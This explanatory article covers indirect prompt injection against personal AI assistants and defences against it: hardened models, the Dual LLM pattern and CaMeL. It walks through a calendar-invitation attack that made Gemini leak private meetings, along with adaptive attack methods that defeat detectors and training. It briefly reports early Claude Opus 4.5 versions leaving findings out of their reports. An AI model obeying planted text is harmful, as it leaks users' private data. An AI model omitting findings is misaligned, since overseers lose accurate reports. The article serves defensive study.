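# Isolating private user data from prompt injection in personal AI assistants

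## How a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak private data

A personal AI assistant is an AI agent that acts for one user across that user's accounts, files and services. It sorts email, keeps a calendar, fills in forms and pays for things, often while the user does something else. To do this, it needs access to private data such as passwords, bank details and messages. It also has to read a lot of text that other people wrote, including incoming mail, shared documents, meeting invitations and web pages.

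An attacker can put instructions in text that the assistant will read, and the assistant may follow them as though its user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't address the assistant directly. The assistant could then use the access its user gave it to gather private data and send it to the attacker.

Developers and researchers favor four different defenses. Some developers train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the content it reads. Some researchers have the assistant settle its plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written. Others assume the model will eventually misbehave, and use a separate program to control which data may go to whom. The bluntest defense is to remove a capability that an attack needs. All four address the same weakness, which comes from how these assistants work.

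### The parts of an assistant

Personal AI assistants reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and it has since been downloaded more than 10 million times, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI presented its Dots three weeks after Muse, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their release to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Google first showed its agent in May as Gemini Spark and now calls it Tasks in Gemini. It became free in six countries from 17 November, according to Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste*. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* illustrates the access involved: its writer let Gemini log in to his electricity company's website through Google's password manager, go through old bills in his email,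 and check out a purchase with Google Pay.

Each product is built around a large language model, which takes in text (and images) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. When the user makes a request, the harness assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, the request, a description of the available tools and anything relevant it has kept from earlier sessions. The model may reply with an answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as search the inbox or create a calendar entry. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop can repeat many times for a single request.

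Memory is mostly stored text that the harness gives back to the model later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes Dots that carry context from one channel to another, so that a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. If the harness saves a planted instruction with that context, the instruction can return in a later, unrelated task.

Muse gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. The harness and the user's working files occupy one isolated part of it, and the security-sensitive services run outside that part. Meta separated them because it expects the isolated part to process untrusted data, meaning anything that someone other than the user may have written or altered. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that an agent like this "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads".

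The model acts only through tool calls, which other software executes. A defender can therefore put a program between the model and that software to block an action, whatever the model has produced.

### One stream of text

The harness combines the user's request with other text, such as the body of an email from a stranger, and passes it all to the model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the whole problem to the fact that they follow instructions wherever they appear in that sequence.

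Developers label which parts of the model's input came from the user and which came from a tool. But these labels are tokens, like the rest of the input. The model learns in training to take them into account, and it mostly does, but nothing in the software forces it to. Its output also varies from run to run, so the same planted text may fail several times and then work. Training can make a model much less likely to obey planted text, but it can't guarantee that the model never will.

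Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data.

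One might not be enough, either, because plenty of legitimate work involves acting on what a document says. A parent who forwards a letter from school and asks the assistant to deal with it wants the assistant to follow the letter's instructions. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user meant, which the wording of the instruction may not show.

### The calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack of this type against Gemini. Google had connected Gemini to Google Calendar so that users could ask about their schedules. To answer, Gemini read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of their events, and anyone who can send an invitation can write its description.

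SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) divides the attack into three stages. First, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation whose description contained a plain-language instruction and no malicious code. Second, when the victim asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule, Gemini loaded the relevant events, which put the attacker's instruction in the same input as the victim's question. Third, Gemini followed the instruction. It summarised the victim's meetings, including private ones, and created a new calendar event with the summary in its description, while showing the victim only a harmless reply.

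The data leaked through the new event, which the attacker could see in some enterprise set-ups, according to SiliconANGLE. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports the exposure without that restriction, so the number of organisations at risk is hard to judge. The victim had to ask about their own calendar, but did not have to click on anything, accept anything or make any mistake. Both outlets describe the attack as needing no user interaction, which is slightly overstated.

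Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Both outlets report a demonstration by researchers, and neither mentions a real victim or describes the fix.

The case is hard to guard against because both the planted text and the action it triggered looked ordinary. The text read like something a user might plausibly ask for, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording had little to detect. Miggo drew the same conclusion about pattern-based defences. The assistant then leaked the data by creating a calendar event, which disclosed private information only because an outside party could read the event.

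### Three conditions for theft

Willison's essay traces such cases to three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. In the Gemini case, the victim's meetings were the private data, the invitation was the untrusted content, and an event visible to the attacker was the channel for leaking them.

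Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into stealing private data. As evidence, he lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the specific route by which data could leave. The list shows that the problem recurs across companies, but it is weaker evidence of how often criminals exploit it, since it records researchers' reports.

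Closing the routes for leaking data one at a time is slow because there are so many. Data can leave in the address of a web request, a loaded image, or a link that the assistant offers and the user clicks. A single tool can also provide more than one of the three capabilities. An email connection supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anybody can write to the inbox. Willison's starkest example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three. It could read private code and public issue reports, which an attacker can file, and it could publish proposed changes.

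Users may also not realize what their assistant can read. The Straits Times reports that a Meta employee was startled when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messenger she had never knowingly linked to it. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Notifications contain both private data and untrusted content, because anyone who can message the phone can put text in them.

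Breaking up the combination means giving up one of the three, and people want them all. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an agent's help with his email and bills but does not trust any commercially available agent with the access it would need.

### What the attacker is assumed to control

A claim that a defence works means little unless its designers state their threat model, which describes the attacker they are defending against. Research on assistants uses two threat models, which differ mainly in how much the attacker can do.

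| | Usual model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Some of the content that the assistant reads, such as an email, an invitation or a web page. The user's own request is trustworthy. | Everything the model outputs, including its tool calls, and some or all of the outside services it deals with. Only the program that enforces the rules is trustworthy. |
| What the attacker knows | How such assistants generally work and, in the more demanding tests, how the defence works | Everything the model receives, including the user's requests and their timing |
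| What the attacker wants | Private data, or a change to the assistant's actions or the user's records | Private data that the user has not agreed to release to the attacker |
| Example | A stranger who sends a calendar invitation | A dishonest model provider, or someone who has tampered with the model's training |

The usual model fits the Gemini case exactly, but its weakness is that it treats the user's request as safe. People paste text into requests, and Clubic notes that users in the United States can now give Gemini a task by forwarding an email to it. A stranger's text then becomes part of the request, and a defence based on this model lets an attacker's instructions through.

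Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, adopt the stronger threat model for GAAP, a system that checks an assistant's disclosures against the user's permissions. They assume that the attacker writes the model's output, so they treat a bad tool call the same way whether it results from planted text, a poisoned model or an ordinary model error. Because this assumption is so pessimistic, GAAP is designed only to protect the secrecy of private data, not to prevent other damage.

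The threat model should include mistakes. According to The Straits Times, Meta employees complained that Muse had sent them other people's messages, and one received two bank balances that were not his. Meta called the episodes isolated incidents and said many were hallucinations, output that the AI model had made up. If either balance was genuine, somebody's private data reached an outsider with no apparent attacker. Even the stronger threat model would not cover every such accident, because a server that mixes up two accounts leaks data without the AI model making any tool call.

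### The vocabulary of defence

In Stanley and colleagues' running example, a user asks the assistant to check in for a flight. The assistant has to give the airline personal details such as the user's date of birth and rewards number. The example illustrates most of the concepts the defences rely on.

Confidentiality means that data reaches only permitted parties, so sending the passport number to anyone the user has not approved violates it. Integrity means that an attacker cannot alter actions or records. Planted text that makes the assistant cancel the booking violates integrity even if no private data leaks. A defence can protect one of these properties well but do nothing for the other. The Gemini attack violated both by exposing meetings and adding a calendar event that the user had never requested.

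Control flow is which actions the assistant takes and in what order, such as finding the booking, looking up the date of birth, and then submitting the form. Data flow is which values those actions use. An attacker can target either. Planted text might add an action, such as emailing a stranger, or it might leave the actions unchanged and alter only the address the form is sent to. A defence that fixes the list of actions in advance but doesn't check the values they use won't stop the second kind of attack.

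A system can track values by attaching taints, which are labels that record the private or untrusted data a value came from. The date of birth carries the label "date of birth", and the completed form inherits the labels of everything in it. If the user later asks the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, the confirmation should carry the passport number's label, because it may repeat the number that the airline received at check-in. Searching outgoing text for the number would miss a paraphrase, a summary or a version with the digits rearranged, but the label stays attached to all of these if the system passes it on at every step. Attaching labels, carrying them through each computation and checking them before data leaves is called information-flow control.

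A policy check, which is a program outside the model, allows or blocks each tool call under stated rules. In GAAP, each rule allows or refuses the sharing of one named item with one named party. For example, a rule might allow the passport number to go to the airline. If there is no rule about the friend, the system stops and asks the user. The wording of an email cannot change the program's decision, because the program applies the rules to the labels and the destination, not to the email's text.

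A policy check has to account for everywhere an action sends data. Stanley and colleagues point out that saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the email provider and the recipient. In the Gemini case, an outsider could read the new event, so a check that treated creating an event as writing a private note would have let the data through.

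### Testing a defence

Researchers evaluate a defence by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and its utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completes correctly. Researchers need both figures because an assistant that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

Test results also depend on whether the attacks are tailored to the defence. A static test uses the same fixed collection of attacks against every defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs or optimises attacks to defeat it. For example, a filter that blocks messages containing telltale phrases may stop every attack in a static test but fail against an attacker who knows the phrases and words the instruction differently.

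Willison harshly criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can get past such a product by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance passes one half at 14 attempts and 90% at 45, and sending 45 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, since a weak attack may fail every time. But an adaptive attacker keeps the variants that work, so the calculation probably underestimates a determined attacker's chance of success.

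AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, published in 2024, is the test suite that comes up most often in this field. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack-style messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The settings contain 97 user tasks in total, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as transferring money to the attacker's account or forwarding a confidential email. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security tests.

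In each test, the attacker's text sits somewhere the assistant will look while doing the user's task, such as the file with the bill. After each run, ordinary programs inspect the simulated accounts to check whether the right payee got the money and whether the attacker got any. A full evaluation produces three figures: utility with no attack present, utility under attack, and the attack success rate. Because ordinary programs judge the outcome instead of a language model, the planted text cannot manipulate the scoring.

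AgentDojo comes with ready-made attack wordings, but researchers can substitute their own, so the suite can produce either static or adaptive results. An attack success rate of zero with the ready-made wordings means only that the defence stopped those wordings. An attacker who had studied the defence might still get past it.

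## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Hardening the model is the only one of the four defences that requires no change to the harness, the tools or the user's permissions. A developer who releases a more resistant model improves every assistant that runs on it. The assistant also keeps its flexibility. It can read the letter from school, work out which of the letter's requests the parent wants carried out, and act on those. It would be hard to write a rule in advance that separates those requests from the rest.

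Failure rates have also fallen. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini with an automated attacker that kept refining its most promising attempts. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. On a different test that allows 15 attempts, attacks succeed against the best models of late 2026 about 2% of the time. An optimist could reasonably argue that a problem shrinking this fast doesn't justify rebuilding an assistant.

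### How developers harden a model

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, plant them in the emails, files and web pages of simulated tasks, and train the model to complete the user's task anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini this way on automated attacks that targeted sensitive information, and reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it play against a group of defending models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the injection and still finishing their task, so a defender that refused everything gained nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

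The variety of attacks used in training seems to matter more than the number. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times.

Two cheaper techniques often accompany training. One is to mark the text so that the model can tell trusted passages from untrusted ones, as spotlighting does with special markers. Microsoft uses spotlighting to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The other is a detector, usually a small separate model trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. It scans the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as an attack.

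### What the newest models score

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Many of these results come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that looks for security flaws in AI models. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that in the public contest behind its current benchmark, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and no model was immune. The version Anthropic used contains 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface, according to TechFeed.

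Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, with a larger set of Gray Swan attacks. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. All attacks in the table below are indirect.

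| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
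| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set of attacks and 27.0% on the other, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't establish that Astra is four times easier to hijack. The tracker offers a fairer comparison because Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. iAfrica places Anthropic's models "close behind" Gemini but gives no exact figure for Claude Opus 5.5. At the other end of the ranking, attacks on an open Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time.

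Astra does much better on OpenAI's own test. The share of indirect attacks it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was about threefold. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both the training and the internal test, so the internal score partly measures how well the model has learned to resist one particular attacker.

Results also vary with what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A personal assistant that clicks through websites is closer to the graphical interface setting.

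### The claim of six times fewer failures

When OpenAI presented GPT-Red, it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark than the company's best production model of four months earlier. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but the main threat to a personal assistant is indirect injection.

There is much less evidence of a gain on indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of the indirect ones. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, almost as often as against its predecessor GPT-5.5 (20.8%). OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model in its comparison, and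 it may not have been GPT-5.5. Still, even if the sixfold figure is accurate, it may have little bearing on a personal assistant's safety.

Even the ranking of OpenAI's models depends on who runs the test. Terra and Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's evaluation, but in Anthropic's card, the other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

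Defences that report near-zero failure rates have often failed in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, using methods chosen for each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of this criticism comes from inside the laboratories. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

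Some of the twelve defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to extract forbidden output, and the rest were meant to stop injection. The researchers used four kinds of attack search, all of which work by trying candidates, scoring them and building on the best:

- Gradient-based search uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write better attacks from the scores of earlier ones.
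- Evolutionary search has a language model produce variations on the most successful attacks of each round.
- Human red-teaming relies on people's ingenuity, in this case that of more than 500 participants in an online contest.

Text marking failed against attacks found by evolutionary search. Spotlighting and a related method called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, held the attack success rate as low as 1% on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but evolutionary search raised it above 95% for both. A common approach was to present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, and reminding the model of that task does little against such an attack.

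Training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but evolutionary search raised this to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%, although the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email normally could not. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the model still makes the same tool calls. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run and 95% when they did.

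The 2025 results from Nasr and colleagues don't refute the newest training methods. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they did not test the models of 2026. They also note that adversarial training gave meaningful protection in earlier work on image recognition when developers optimised new attacks during training, at least against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI's contest between GPT-Red and its defenders is much closer to that approach than training on a fixed list of attacks is.

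The newest scores, for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, are weaker evidence because they come from static tests that used curated collections of existing attacks. Tests with human attackers may also understate what a well-equipped attacker can do. In 2025, on a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the human contestants together succeeded in every scenario, while an evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. But by July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that an automated attacker, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on an internal copy of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human attackers.

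Anthropic's browser tests are better evidence for hardening. VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training, and succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Training may not account for all of this large apparent improvement, because Opus 5 was tested in Anthropic's own software, while the Opus 4.8 figure is for the model without its safeguards.

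A system that scores a 0% attack success rate in testing can also fail against a targeted attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but his attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so training a model to ignore injected instructions does not address it.

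### What repeated attempts add

In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, attackers were more likely to succeed when they made more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

The test with these three attempt counts, described in Anthropic's system card for that model, was an older Gray Swan benchmark of tool use, separate from the card's coding tests. Anthropic charted the results twice, once for indirect attacks alone and once with direct attacks and jailbreaks included, which raised the rates. The 63% may therefore include attacks from the user.

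If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, after ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, after a hundred. The measured rate is a little lower at ten attempts and far lower at a hundred.

The most likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. If the attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the averages would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured series. Other mixtures would fit as well, but any such spread in difficulty pulls the average below the independent estimate, because extra attempts rarely succeed in the hardest scenarios and soon become unnecessary in the easiest.

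Assuming that attempts are independent can also considerably overstate the danger from an attacker that adapts. In the coding tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attempts. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 200 would have been about 45%.

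Repetition still makes an attack much more likely to succeed. Shade's success rate rose more than thirtyfold between the first attempt and the 200th. In the illustration above, an attacker who tried a hundred times would almost certainly succeed against a user in one of the breakable scenarios, even though the other scenarios held. An attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular person can also spread the attempts over many people. If an injection that works 0.2% of the time reached 100,000 assistants, it would hijack 200 of them on average.

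### Text that the model should have kept

A hardened model can also resist an injection by dropping the text that contains it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* that an ordinary test counts this as a success. For a personal assistant, it may be a failure. Suppose a friend's email asks the user to bring a passport on Friday. If the assistant leaves the request out of its summary because it looks like an instruction, the summary is wrong and the user has no way of noticing.

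The researchers built 1,168 test cases that distinguish between the ways a model can respond to inserted text. In one, the model has to list every university in a document that contains an inserted question about the location of another university. If the model answers the question, it has obeyed the inserted text. If it adds the university to its list, it has correctly treated the text as data. If it leaves the university out and doesn't answer the question, it has discarded the text. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it keeps the content that the task needs.

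None of the 48 configurations tested, which included open and commercial models as well as published defences, scored high on both security and fidelity. The open model Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. Training it with a method called SecAlign raised security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 71.0%. Another defence reached similar security with 43% to 46% fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity, while GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% and 83.2%. The inserted text was mostly harmless, so these security scores are weak evidence of how often a real attack would work.

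Anthropic accidentally found something similar in simulated tests of early versions of Opus 4.5. In two cases, the model failed to report things it had found, including a fictional note about how to smuggle out a model's weights. Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's training left normal capabilities unaffected, but the checks it describes cover only general ability and excessive refusal. A model could pass both and still omit a sentence from an email without saying so.

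The trade-off may not be permanent. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing inserted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks left out of training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%. However, this was only one training run, and it did not involve attackers who adapt.

### One layer among several

Developers don't claim that training is enough. Anthropic presented its Opus 4.5 results as evidence of "meaningful progress" but warned that determined attackers with time to refine their methods would probably do better. OpenAI plans to combine GPT-Red with human testers, layered safeguards and live monitoring. Google also uses injection detectors, gives Gemini security reminders, removes suspicious web addresses and asks users for confirmation.

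In the coding tests of Claude Opus 4.8, extra safeguards cut the success rate of single injection attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. They helped less against repeated attempts when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, where the success rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

A layer of defense adds more protection if it fails in different circumstances from the model. A detector is also a trained model, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several detectors used together, though they recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Removing a suspicious address or asking the user before sending an email can work even when both the model and the detector have missed the attack, but these checks also need to be tested against attackers who adapt.

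## Planning before reading untrusted content: the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL

With a detector or a confirmation prompt, a model that has read the attacker's text still chooses what to do next. Some researchers regard that as the basic mistake. In their view, untrusted content must never determine the assistant's actions, so the model that chooses them should not read any. It should plan the task from the user's request alone, before the assistant opens any email. How persuasive the planted text is then matters much less, because the planning model never receives it.

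The assistant still has to read an email to summarise it, so the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL divide the work between one model that acts and another that reads the email.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the assistant's work between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and cannot call tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the two models and carries out the planner's tool calls.

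Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and again returns only the name. The planner then instructs the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary. Programmers call this passing a value by reference. It lets the planner direct the whole task without receiving any of the email's text.

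If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model may well follow it. But the model can only produce text, so the inbox is not forwarded, though the summary may be wrong.

This works only if the quarantined model's free text never reaches the planner, since a summary can repeat an injection from the source text. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then safely pass it to the planner.

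He called his own design "pretty bad". The extra complexity bothered him most, because one careless new feature that passes untrusted text to the planner would undo all the protection. He also noticed that the quarantined model's output can still manipulate the user. For example, a summary could persuade someone to copy a scrambled block of their own data into a website, and separating the models does not prevent that.

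### Sending Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a larger gap in the design. In the paper's example, which Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

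The planner can work out the steps from the request: find the notes, extract the address, extract the document's name, fetch the document, send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step or change the order, so the control flow is safe. But the address isn't in the request, so the quarantined model has to extract it from the notes. An attacker who can write to the notes can plant text that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the steps as planned and emails the document to the attacker. The planted text could instead replace the document's name, so that Bob receives a confidential file.

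The attacker could achieve the same effect without an instruction by typing a false address next to Bob's name. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would copy that address.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the Dual LLM pattern to assistants that operate a graphical interface. They point out that the pattern guarantees which function calls run, in what order and under what conditional logic, but does not protect the arguments of those calls or the values that determine whether a condition is met.

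The quarantined model can also leak data that the assistant supplies. To get a reply to a meeting request drafted, the assistant might give the quarantined model both the stranger's email and the user's calendar, and text planted in the email could make the model copy the calendar into the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this by letting the attacker choose how the quarantined model's answer depends on all its inputs, including secrets. Dongol's formal analysis, checked with the proof software Isabelle/HOL, confirms that a Dual LLM assistant without further protection can leak data through a corrupted answer.

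### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close the gap. It keeps the two models but labels every value and adds a check before every tool call.

First, the planner turns the user's request into a complete program. CaMeL uses a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well. Simplified, and in the style of an example that Willison gives, the program for Bob's document might look like this:

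```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes all five lines before the system opens the notes. Real programs are longer. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines and five tool calls.

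Second, an interpreter, which is software that executes code line by line, runs the program. CaMeL has its own interpreter so that it can apply extra rules as the program runs. The program calls the quarantined model as a function that takes text and returns a value. If the program fails, the planner writes a new version, which *ToolFence* (2026) describes as error-driven regeneration. This step needs care because an error message that quoted the meeting notes would expose the planner to a stranger's text.

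Third, the interpreter attaches two labels to each value. Sources records where the value came from, and Readers records who may see it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The readers of a calendar event, for example, might be the user and the invitees. Its description would count as trusted only if the user wrote it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so Bob's address carries the label of the notes it came from. The quarantined model cannot remove labels because it never handles them.

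Fourth, a policy decides whether each tool call may go ahead. A policy is a short Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For example, one of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

### Where CaMeL stops the attack

In the Bob example, CaMeL runs the first four lines whether or not someone has tampered with the notes. It opens the notes, takes whatever address and name the quarantined model returns, and fetches the file. The important check is at the last line, which would send data out.

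Willison's simplified policy for sending email requires only that the recipient be trusted. This would stop a document from going to the attacker's address, but it would not stop the wrong document from going to Bob. To stop both attacks, a policy must also check that the recipient is one of the document's permitted readers. The table shows how a policy with both conditions would work.

| What the notes lead to | What the policy finds | Result |
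|---|---|---|
| Bob's address and the right document | Bob is on the user's trusted list and may read the document | The email goes out |
| The attacker's address | The recipient is unknown and is not a permitted reader | CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user |
| Bob's address and a confidential file | Bob is trusted but is not a permitted reader | CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user |
| Bob's address and another file that he may read | Both conditions hold | Bob gets the wrong file, but no secret leaks |
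| Bob's correct new address, not yet on the list | The recipient is unknown | CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user, although nothing is wrong |

The last row shows the limit of labels. An address from the notes carries the same label whether Bob or an attacker put it there, so the policy can't use the label to distinguish the two cases. It has to check the address against a list that somebody maintains or ask the user. Asking works only if the user actually looks at the address, because a user who approves every request out of habit will approve the attacker's address too.

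Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, catches some of these problems earlier by examining the planner's program before anything runs. In one example, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. CaMeLoT marks the recipient as tainted, rejects the program, and sends the planner a description of the fault so it can try again. A better program might look Bob up in the user's contacts, which an outsider is less likely to control.

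Checking a program before it runs avoids running one that would fail, but it can't replace the check at the program's last line. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depended on facts known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

### What CaMeL guarantees

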